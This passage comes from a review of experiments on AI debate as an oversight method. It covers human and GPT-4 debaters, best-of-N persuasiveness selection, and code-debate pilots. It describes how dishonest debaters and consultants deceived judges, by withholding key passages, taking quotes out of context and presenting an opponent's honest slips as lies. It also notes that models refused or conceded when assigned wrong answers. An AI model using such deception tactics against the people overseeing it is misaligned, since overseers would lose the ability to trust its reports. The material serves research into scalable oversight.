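The stricter scheme reduced wrong answers in first judgments with arguments by 7.1 percentage points, but it also reduced correct answers by 12.2 points, so judges lost nearly two correct answers for each wrong one they avoided. Excluding abstentions, judges under the stricter scheme were right about 82% of the time with or without arguments. Under the simple scheme, they were right 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without. Arguments may therefore reduce accuracy most when judges feel obliged to choose, but the difference is too small to be sure.

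### How the writers defended wrong answers

To check whether poor writing explained the result, Parrish and colleagues reread all the arguments on four randomly chosen texts. They scored each from 1 to 10, where 10 was the best argument they could imagine for that answer. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Of the counter-arguments, 90% of those for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong ones responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The writers had evidently made a serious effort on both sides. Because the raters compared each argument with the best possible case for the same answer, the scores do not show that wrong answers were nearly as convincing as correct ones.

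Parrish and colleagues also noted the writers' strategies on five questions from each text, and found that these depended on the kind of question. When one answer was clearly right and another plainly false, the honest writers pointed to the key facts, while the dishonest writers took facts out of context or lied. Parrish and colleagues thought the dishonest side was at a strong disadvantage on these questions.

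The published example is a question about the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying off a group of people. In both answer options the ship must deliver its passengers unharmed, to its master in the correct one and to bounty hunters in the wrong one. The dishonest side quoted the ship's remark that its "masters" would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The honest side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's statement that its masters only wished to "question and examine" the passengers.

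The dishonest side countered that the honest argument was deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent, and quoted a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare. The passengers are in a trap, but that does not make the ship's masters bounty hunters. A judge has to notice that the dishonest side has changed the subject from who the masters are to whether they mean harm.

Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to such a question could be defensible, with one just better or more complete, and the arguments for each seemed about equally convincing. Parrish and colleagues suspected that these questions made debate especially difficult, but they did not test this by reporting accuracy separately for factual and interpretive questions. They also did not count how often writers used each strategy, so we don't know how often a fact taken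 out of context won over the judge.

The judges' own accounts suggest that wrong arguments could win by being detailed, since a dishonest writer can supply detail as easily as an honest one. In the survey after the pilot, many judges said they looked for logical inconsistencies and used the excerpts to rule answers out. Several also said they chose the option with the more detailed answer, which fits the advantage that longer arguments had with the crowdworkers.

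### Why the arguments did not help

After the single-round experiment, Parrish and colleagues suggested that the problem might be that the arguments were written independently. Adding counter-arguments to test this made no difference. But one reply is a weak test of debate, because the last speaker can still misquote or lie without being answered, and the honest side cannot respond when accused of deception.

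Time pressure explains little of this result. In the first study's pilot, judges were almost equally accurate with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. The second study gave judges five minutes, and the arguments still didn't help. Judges in its pilot typically needed only 73 seconds to read the opening arguments and excerpts and give a first answer, so five minutes left ample time to read both sides and check some excerpts against the story.

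Judges probably made most of their mistakes on questions that a careful reader of the whole text could answer, rather than on debatable ones. When Pang and colleagues gave new readers unlimited time with the texts, the majority answer of three readers was correct on 93.5% of questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones. The readers marked 98.5% of questions as answerable and unambiguous. Judges in the debate studies were right only about 70 to 75% of the time, even though they had two options instead of four. Debate could still fail on questions with clear answers, because a reader can be sure of a character's motives after 5,000 words and yet be unable to prove them to someone else with 500 characters and three excerpts.

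Michael and colleagues proposed another explanation, which is that judges could already search the story and may have learned more by skimming it than by reading the arguments. The short judging times in the first study support this, and so does the finding that judges who read the arguments did no better than those who ignored them. It also explains why excerpts helped, since judges could use them to find the relevant parts of the story. But even with the story and the excerpts, judges were much less accurate than careful readers, so good arguments could still have improved their accuracy. In a later experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story, let judges question the debaters and let debates continue until the judge was ready to decide. Debate helped in that experiment, and these changes may together explain why.

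## Live debates between skilled human debaters, which helped judges (2023)

Michael and colleagues kept the QuALITY questions but hid the story from the judge and changed almost everything else about the debates. In this setup, judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser.

### Debates that lasted until the judge was ready

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Competitive debaters are used to defending whichever side they are given, which partly addresses Irving and Askell's concern that people would argue badly for wrong answers.

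Michael and colleagues chose questions that all careful readers had answered correctly but most hurried readers had not. They left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could answer, because a single quotation would have ended the debate.

The judge began by giving a probability for each answer. In 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%, so the wording of the question rarely revealed much about the answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that they took turns, each writing up to 750 characters per round, of which 250 could be verified quotes. After every round the judge updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see. The judge could also ask questions or demand evidence before deciding whether to continue.

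The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. The penalty was meant to be small enough that a judge with real doubts would continue. A judge who is 90% sure expects to score about −0.47 by stopping, before the penalty for earlier rounds. If another round would raise that confidence to 92%, the expected score before penalties rises to about −0.40, a gain of about 0.07 for a penalty of 0.05. Debaters scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for their own answer, with no penalty for length. The scores counted only towards a leaderboard, and judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored.

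### The same question with and without an opponent

One question was about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents in Stockholm. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater had a strong quotation from Pashkov, who says at the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the arrested Cubans say that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge thought this had little to do with the arms sale and lowered the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 30%. Over the next two rounds, the honest debater showed that Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, and that he left an invoice stolen from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge noticed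 that these events came after the sale and that the dishonest debater had not contested them, and finished at 99% for the correct answer.

This judge continued twice, so the score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11. Stopping after the opening statements would have meant a wrong verdict and a score of log₂(0.3), or about −1.74.

In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds, repeating the line about disturbances and bringing up the Cuban missile crisis. The judge suspected something was missing and asked what evidence a supporter of the other answer would use, then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant admitted that the Cubans had been arrested but not that Pashkov had framed them. The judge finally put 60% on the wrong answer, noting that evidence might be hidden, and scored log₂(0.4) − 0.50, or about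 −1.82.

Michael and colleagues selected this question because it shows the contrast well, so it doesn't tell us how often an opponent makes such a difference. The results for all 413 sessions do:

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
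| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultancies quoted more of the story on average (5.8%) than debates did (3.5%), so the amount of evidence cannot explain the difference. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, while a consultant has to back every claim with quotations.

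Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Assuming half of the consultants were dishonest, judges were right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. A dishonest consultant could not count on reaching 50% deception by refusing to answer questions and leaving the judge to guess, because the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, and silence would suggest that it is wrong.

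Judges' confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts to trust. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Confident errors also explain the low average scores, because putting 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6 before any penalty. A judge who put 50% on each answer at the start and stopped would have scored −1, better than the average in every setting except human debate.

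When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters, judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest and only 74% of the time when it was honest, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot, while honest advice still left some doubt. GPT-4 also debated badly, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. In its debate on *The Cool War*, both sides kept returning to the line about disturbances until the judge called the exchange "circular" and ended it, giving the correct answer a 65% probability.

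Michael and colleagues took the results from all four settings as evidence that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate (from 78% to 84%) and consultancy less accurate (from 80% to 74%). Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, but the GPT-4 debates did not differ significantly from either human setting. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may also have made it a weak liar, for reasons mostly unrelated to skill at argument. Khan and colleagues later found that debates between more persuasive language models helped human judges.

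### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Michael and colleagues reread every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the mistakes to find out why judges erred. The percentages are consistent with 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies, so 8% of the debates would be two. A verdict could have several tags, and the debates averaged 2.4.

| What went wrong | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
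|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge decided on superficial behavior | 13% | 8% |
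| Question or marked answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Honest side said something false and was exposed | 8% | 4% |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 4% | 4% |
| Answer needed a large inference from the text | 4% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

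The table doesn't show how much any of these mistakes raises the chance of a wrong verdict, because nobody tagged the correct verdicts. Stopping after one round, for example, can also end in a correct verdict. In a debate on *The Five Hells of Orion*, the judge had to decide whether a prisoner and his captor both felt excitement or both felt alarm. The judge reasoned that a prisoner would hardly be excited, put 99% on alarm after the opening statements, stopped there, and was right. To measure the risk of stopping early, we would need to know how many debates with correct verdicts also ended after one round.

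The tags also depend on hindsight, because the four researchers who did the error analysis knew each debate's outcome. All four had taken part in the debates as debaters or judges.

Inattention was the most common judge error in the debates, accounting for nine cases (38%) in which the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge did not take it in. Only one wrongly judged debate was hard for an attentive judge to follow, and Michael and colleagues did not find that obfuscated arguments, which had troubled the OpenAI team, were a significant problem. This may be because a debater can often settle a question about a short story by quoting the right passage, whereas a quotation rarely settles a long physics argument.

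The most common tag for something the dishonest side did was playing to a false intuition, at 29%. Judges began with almost no opinion about which answer was right, so these intuitions probably came from general expectations about people and stories. The consultant who brought up the Cuban missile crisis relied on such an expectation, because a reader who knows the history will expect a Russian spy to arm Cubans against the United States. The experiment did not test what happens when judges start with strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested this with claims about COVID-19.

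Stopping after one round accounts for 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, and stopping right after changing sides accounts for another 8%. In both cases, the debaters had no chance to challenge the judge's final reasoning. One such debate was about the opening of *The Avenger*, in which Robert kills Peter, and whether Robert had fully embraced cold logic. The honest debater quoted the tear on Robert's cheek after the killing. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic" who does not understand love or hate. The judge then ended the debate, giving the wrong answer a 70% probability.

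According to the dishonest debater's own summary, the story opens with the killing and then jumps back in time. Robert therefore claims to be purely logical before he sheds the tear, and the honest debater could have pointed this out in a second round. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening statements or after changing their minds, but they did not test this rule. They had expected judges to keep going because the penalty was small, and suspect they had not allowed for the time and effort of another round.

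Rhetoric and style have a share of only 8%, and superficial behavior adds at most another 13%. These low figures are weak evidence that style does little harm. A judge swayed by a confident tone may still give a sensible reason for the verdict, and the taggers had no way to tell that tone was the cause. The table also leaves out correct verdicts, which style can influence too. In a debate on *The Princess and the Physicist*, the judge put 99% on the correct side, but complained that the other side's emojis were annoying and that this would count against it "even if B's the honest debater".

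The most common tag, at 46%, is an honest debater's failure to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues argue that such errors should become rarer as debaters improve, but better debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers. The analysis has no equivalent figure for dishonest debaters, because the researchers could look up what the honest side had missed, but to find the dishonest side's missed chances they would have had to invent new deceptions and guess whether the judge would have believed them. They acknowledge that some of the 84% accuracy may be due to dishonest debaters' mistakes.

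An honest debater can also lose by being caught in an error that is irrelevant to the question. In one debate, the question was what the title of the story *Jupiter's Joke* meant. The honest debater wrongly said that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter, and the dishonest debater quoted the line that places them on Mars. The honest debater admitted the error, which had no bearing on the title. The judge called it a "flat-out lie", the second from that side, and put 90% on the wrong answer, even though the dishonest debater had found no direct evidence of the plot it described.

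In a debate on *Stalemate in Space*, the honest debater lied on purpose. The dishonest debater exposed the lie, and the judge assigned 99% probability to the wrong answer. The 2018 proposal called for judges to punish any exposed falsehood, on the assumption that the best honest debaters would have no reason to tell one. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because human debaters misread and misremember. They told judges just to work out which answer was correct, but the judges still usually turned against anyone they caught lying. If honest debaters make mistakes, a dishonest debater can gain by looking for harmless ones and presenting them as lies.

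In consultancies, the judges' main problem was getting the evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts, the judge never obtained the key passage from a dishonest consultant. In feedback sessions, participants worked out tactics for both roles. A dishonest consultant could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or pretend to cooperate. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had avoided.

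One judge used this method successfully on *Muck Man*, a story in which doctors alter people's bodies for life on other planets. The consultant claimed that the main benefit of the alteration was superhuman powers, and after five rounds the judge was 75% convinced. But the consultant's quotations had gaps, and the judge kept asking for the missing words. Those words showed that hardly anyone wanted the alteration and that a law let convicts shorten their sentences by accepting it. The judge finished after nine rounds with 90% confidence in the correct answer. Michael and colleagues describe this outcome as atypical. In a debate, the opponent would have had a strong reason to quote the missing words in the first round.

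### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Debate did not help judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment with single arguments, or when Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments. The 2023 experiment differed from both in nearly every feature:

| Feature | Single arguments (2022) | Counter-arguments (2022) | Live debate (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Only the debaters' quotations |
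| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | The same group as the debaters |
| Form of the verdict | One of two answers | Seven-point scale with abstention | Probability for each answer |
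| Compared with | Story, with or without excerpts | Story and excerpts | One adviser, wrong half the time |

Michael and colleagues attribute the improvement to three of these changes. Debaters who lied had to expect a challenge because another round could always follow, judges could ask about whatever confused them, and judges could no longer skim the story instead of relying on the debate. All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment changed everything at once, so it cannot show that the longer exchange alone caused the improvement. In the pilot, debates without questions from the judge had often confused both judges and debaters, which suggests that the questions mattered, but this was an informal impression.

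The 2023 experiment also used a different baseline. It compared hearing two sides with hearing one, while the 2022 experiments compared having arguments with having none. The short debates of 2022 might also have beaten a single adviser who was wrong half the time, but nobody tested this. No judges in 2023 read both sides' quotations without the arguments, the condition in which Parrish and colleagues' judges had done best. The consultants gave longer quotations, so quantity alone was not enough to match the debates, but a balanced set of quotations might have been.

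Double consultancy, in which the judge sees both cases but no replies, would help separate these effects. Elasky and colleagues tried a version of this in preliminary experiments with AI judges on programming problems. Adding a second adviser had no detectable effect on the larger judge model's accuracy and significantly reduced the smaller one's. This suggests that a second opinion cannot replace criticism, though the result may not apply to people reading stories.

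### The dispute over the size of the effect

The user habryka (2023) shared the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, in a post called *Debate helps supervise human experts*. One commenter thought the result was effectively negative because the improvement was small, only one of the reported accuracy differences between settings was significant, and its p-value of 0.04 had not been adjusted for the number of comparisons.

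The numbers support the complaint about precision. If judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, as the error table implies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06.

Michael replied that the team had not adjusted for other comparisons because human debate against human consultancy was the main one, and they had expected a difference there from the start. This defence is reasonable, but the team developed the consultancy baseline only in June, four months after it began collecting debates, so it had not settled the details of the main comparison before the experiment started. The commenter also suspected that academics will present any result as positive. Michael replied that the result really was positive, and that a paper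 on a negative result would have said so. Another commenter noted that some of the same researchers had already published two negative results on debate.

Michael gave several reasons to expect a small effect. Each debate took about two person-hours, which limited the sample. The debaters also had only a small advantage, which was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read. A patient judge can make up for much of that by questioning a consultant, and Michael expected debate to help more as the gap in knowledge grows. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the gap was about the same throughout. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael cautioned that the result came from only one domain.

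Another problem is that debates began in February, consultancies in June and GPT-4 sessions in July, and participants came and went in between. Michael and colleagues therefore checked whether the choice of story or question determined whether judges were right, and found little sign that it did. They also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges. In that model, the odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in consultancy as in debate, and the difference remained just significant (p = 0.0487).

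The model did not account for differences between debaters or the effects of practice. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancies. This difference in experience could have favored debate, although practice would also have helped dishonest consultants.

The experiment also had no condition in which judges answered without help. Their opening probabilities were close to 50%, but people who feel unsure may still guess better than chance. Khan and colleagues later found that people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. If that figure held for the 2023 judges, debate raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points and consultancy by about 14. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different questions and judges.

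Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the official answers to estimate that even an expert would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or wrongly marked. In the forum discussion, another member of the team argued that more careful judging could raise accuracy in debates to 90% or more. This team member and Michael had judged 36 of the human debates between them and got every one right. However, they were the two best judges in the group and had helped design the experiment, so their record may overstate what ordinary judges could achieve with more care.

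## Language models selected for persuasiveness before human judges (2024)

When GPT-4 argued both sides in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues tried again with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. Software kept the version most likely to persuade a judge. People who read these debates picked the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

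### Three rounds before 21 trained judges

Each debate lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. They were prompted to make a case in round one, criticise the opponent in round two and answer criticism in round three. Debaters had up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so a judge read at most 900 words from the models under either protocol. The questions came from QuALITY and had to meet much the same criteria as those in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

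Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and trained them on easier questions, showing them the correct answer after each verdict. They kept 21, dropping people who often disagreed with the other judges or explained their verdicts poorly. They ignored accuracy when choosing, because a developer supervising a more capable system wouldn't have the correct answers either. When they checked later, ranking the judges by accuracy gave almost the same order.

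The main test produced 953 verdicts on 47 questions. On some questions a judge read a finished transcript, and on others the same judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Debate beat consultancy both with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and with live questioning (p = 0.048). The 60% baseline for unaided judges came from a separate experiment with 24 questions, so the gain of 28 percentage points over that baseline is approximate.

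Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. It also weakens one of Michael and colleagues' explanations for the success of their live debates, that judges could ask about whatever confused them. But Khan and colleagues' judges could speak only twice and could not prolong a debate until they were satisfied.

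Judges' confidence was a better guide to whether their verdicts were correct than it had been in 2023. Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, which left verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of these were correct. If accuracy was 88% overall, the discarded verdicts were right about 77% of the time and included about two-thirds of all the errors. In the 2023 debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. The 2024 judges had practised with a calibration game and could not report more than 95% confidence, which may have helped.

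Pooling several judges' verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to 95–98%. But each judge had read a different debate on the question, so pooling may have compensated for bad arguments by the honest side as well as bad judging.

### Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments

The method for choosing arguments is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates. It does not change the debater model itself. For each argument, it works as follows:

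1. The debater model writes N candidate arguments, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. Software checks each candidate's quotations against the story and marks them as verified or unverified.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which acts as a judge and cannot see the story, reads the debate so far with one candidate added. In place of the opponent's next argument, it reads a stock line declaring that the opponent's answer is the best choice.
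4. The software records the probability that this model judge would pick the debater's answer, then repeats the process for the other candidates.
5. The candidate with the highest probability goes into the debate, and the software discards the rest.

In a published example, the debater had to argue that a story's narrator did not regard Gorb as a hero. One candidate argument quoted the narrator dismissing him with "Good-by, Mr. Gorb." Another quoted the narrator's annoyance but also mentioned his appreciation of Gorb's cleverness. The model judge gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% after the first argument and 95.4% after the second, so the first would go into the debate.

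Both sides used this method, so the dishonest debater also presented the most persuasive of 16 attempts. But the stock line contains no criticism, so the method favors arguments that look convincing before anyone attacks them. The method can also choose only from arguments the model already writes. If a deceptive trick appears in one argument out of 1,000, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates contains it is only 1.6%. Training that changes a debater's weights could make such a trick common.

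### Why persuasiveness helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection or revision. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Opponents debated each of 291 questions twice, swapping answers in between so that neither gained from defending the easier answer. A debater's win rate is the share of verdicts in its favor.

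Win rates depend on the opponent, so Khan and colleagues converted them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The Elo formula predicts that a debater rated E₁ wins a share of 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)) of its debates against one rated E₂. A program adjusts the ratings until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the actual ones. Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 when it chose from 16 arguments, and Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 when it chose from four. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 59% of debates between them.

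A win for a wrong answer raises this rating as much as a win for a correct one. Khan and colleagues therefore also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct answers and defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the difference between these two ratings determines how often the judge is right. If the rating for correct answers is 100 points higher, the judge is right 64% of the time, and if it is 200 points higher, 76% of the time. If selection raised both ratings equally, the judge's accuracy would not change.

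In the tournament, more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when defending correct answers. On a separate set of questions, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, reaching 76% with the most persuasive debaters. One likely reason is that selection favored better evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and the model that chose between arguments had instructions not to trust unverified quotes. The story usually contains more support for the correct answer, so searching for convincing quotes should help the debater defending that answer more.

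In consultancy, selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. This imbalance can lower a judge's accuracy. For example, if a judge accepts 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, and the two are equally common, the judge is right 75% of the time. If selection raises these acceptance rates to 95% and 60%, accuracy falls to 67.5%.

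All of these results on increasing persuasiveness were measured with model judges, and none of the debaters that people judged had learned from human verdicts. In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by the winning human debaters of 2023, but tested it only before a model judge. It rated above the original GPT-3.5-Turbo but below Claude 2.0.

Only one experiment, with 519 verdicts, tested weaker debaters before human judges. Judges were less accurate after debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo than after debates by GPT-4 models. This fits the pattern, but the models and questions both differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in an early GPT-4 trial without selection and in the later GPT-4 experiments. The underlying model's ability may therefore have affected human judges' accuracy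 more than the choice among 16 arguments did.

People and models may also find different arguments persuasive. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced very similar results with human judges, although model judges had put them 139 points apart. Valentine, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in an online discussion that human debaters who knew they faced a model judge would probably try odd adversarial tactics. Valentine thought these tactics might break the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, but that this would be weak evidence against debate with human judges, because models are much more vulnerable to strange attacks. The study did not test the reverse case, in which a debater learns from many verdicts what persuades people.

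### Why people still chose wrong answers

Human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts in the main test, after 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Those percentages are consistent with 57 wrong verdicts after debates and 104 after consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, then tagged the causes of the wrong verdicts. A verdict could have several causes, and the table omits three causes that never exceeded 4%.

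| What went wrong | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor evidence | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer needed a large inference | 14% | 4% |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 9% | 1% |
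| Judge relied on a false intuition | 5% | 3% |
| Honest side did not address the judge's questions | 5% | 3% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

In debates, the main problem was that the honest debater argued poorly. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but the honest debater quoted a different one or repeated a quotation it had already used. In one debate, the judge had to decide what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator are both visitors from other worlds. Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars.

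The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's description of the tourist business and attributed it to Paul. The honest debater objected that the narrator was speaking, but supported this only by repeating Paul's line about meat in all three rounds. In the story, that line answers a question ending "I asked him", so a slightly longer quotation would have shown who was speaking. The judge could not tell who was speaking and picked the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the interface had highlighted the dishonest debater's quotation as verified, although the software had checked only the words and not who said them.

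In consultancies, the judge usually failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. One question was why nobody in a small town had heard of Haron Gorka, who is an interstellar visitor. The consultant claimed that Gorka was using a false name and quoted one puzzled resident after another. The judge asked whether Gorka might be a visitor from space or using his real name, but the consultant never quoted the line in which the visitors describe "visiting every habitable star system". The judge saw no evidence for the correct answer and rejected it with 55% confidence. The judge could not detect the lie from this omission alone, because an honest consultant would also have had no such evidence to quote if Gorka had been an ordinary man with a false name.

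False intuitions account for only 5% of the debates that judges got wrong, compared with 29% in 2023, although the two teams may have applied their labels differently. The 2024 list has no label for rhetoric or style. In the 2024 debates, the same model wrote both sides from nearly identical prompts, which asked for a "scholarly yet assertive tone". Neither side was likely to have a large advantage in style, so the experiment could not show how much such an advantage would mislead people.

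### What verified quotes can and cannot prevent

The software checked whether each quotation matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capitalization. It highlighted matches in green and any other text that the debater had marked as a quotation in yellow. In a survey of 16 judges during the trials, 81% said that they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered, but only with a model judge. The judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations chosen by the two sides, less accurate when it also saw their arguments, and least accurate when it saw the arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that excerpts chosen by the two sides helped human judges, while the accompanying arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues always showed their human judges the arguments too, because they wanted debates that people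 would find natural to read, so their study doesn't show whether the arguments helped those judges.

Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a consistent version of the story in which the wrong answer is true. The honest debater could only contradict it, and the judge, who has not read the story, would have no way to choose between the two accounts. The study's results therefore apply only where debaters can show the judge independently verified evidence.

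Other subjects would need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. It is less clear what evidence a debater could offer for knowledge that came from training and has no source to quote. Even with these short stories, in a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

### Code debates without a convincing liar

A test of debate also needs a dishonest debater that can deceive the judge. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because a long story contains passages that make a wrong answer look true. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, their models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. When a debater concedes, the judge is right only because the model knew the answer and revealed it, which makes debate look better than it is.

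A group at New York University met the same problem when it moved from stories to computer code. It made the move because hiding a story from judges gives debaters only more information, and the group wanted debaters who understood more than the judges. Rein (2024), in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, describes two small pilots with five judges who could not program, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. The judges saw a short program and an input, and had to decide which of two outputs the program would produce. They could search the web.

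The first pilot used fairly easy problems and GPT-4-Turbo. One program counted the sentences that begin with "I". The input was "Hello world", so the correct output was 0. A consultant defending the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition through an abstract, metaphorical logic in the program. The judge kept asking for a concrete reason, never got one and rejected the answer. In a debate on another problem, the dishonest debater admitted that its answer was implausible.

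For the second pilot, the group used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus. It also gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps to make its lies more concrete. Claude refused to take part if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. Even without such hints, it often refused or switched to the correct answer on easy problems. It did this less on the harder problems, but the honest side also made more mistakes on them.

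In each pilot, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates. They were right in all 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. With so few sessions, these differences could easily be due to chance. The second pilot's consultancies also included few attempts at deception, since the average confidence figures imply that eight of the ten consultants defended the correct answer. Judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 66% when the consultant defended it and 88% when the consultant argued against it, so they learned more from bad arguments for wrong answers than from honest advice.

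The group abandoned this version of the project. Rein did not take the pilots as evidence against debate, because the high accuracy in consultancy made the test invalid. If a judge who hears only the liar is already right every time, an opponent has no mistakes to correct, so debate cannot improve accuracy. High accuracy in debate would not have been reassuring either, since the judges might still have failed against a competent liar.

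The transcripts suggest simpler explanations for the high accuracy in consultancy than people being good at catching liars by questioning them. The models contradicted themselves, gave vague answers and changed sides, and one judge found the answer independently by working through a program step by step. None of this would protect a judge from a capable system arguing about something the judge could not work out.

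The pilots also lacked anything like verified quotes. Rein pointed out that a dishonest debater could in principle invent rules for the programming language, even ones that matched what a beginner would guess from the command names. Judges could have checked such rules on the web, but they averaged fewer than two searches per debate and sometimes searched only for a variable name, from which they could learn nothing about the language.

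Rein suggested using models that had not learned to avoid misleading people, or training models specifically to be persuasive when wrong. More capable models do not remove the need for this. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code again, using newer models and model judges. On code, debate raised judge accuracy by 7.6 percentage points over consultancy for the strongest pair of models, while two weaker pairs showed no clear gain. But the second debater was free to agree with the first, so no debater was instructed to defend a wrong answer. When the second debater was mistaken, the judges often sided with it.

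## Judges who already believe the wrong answer (2025–2026)

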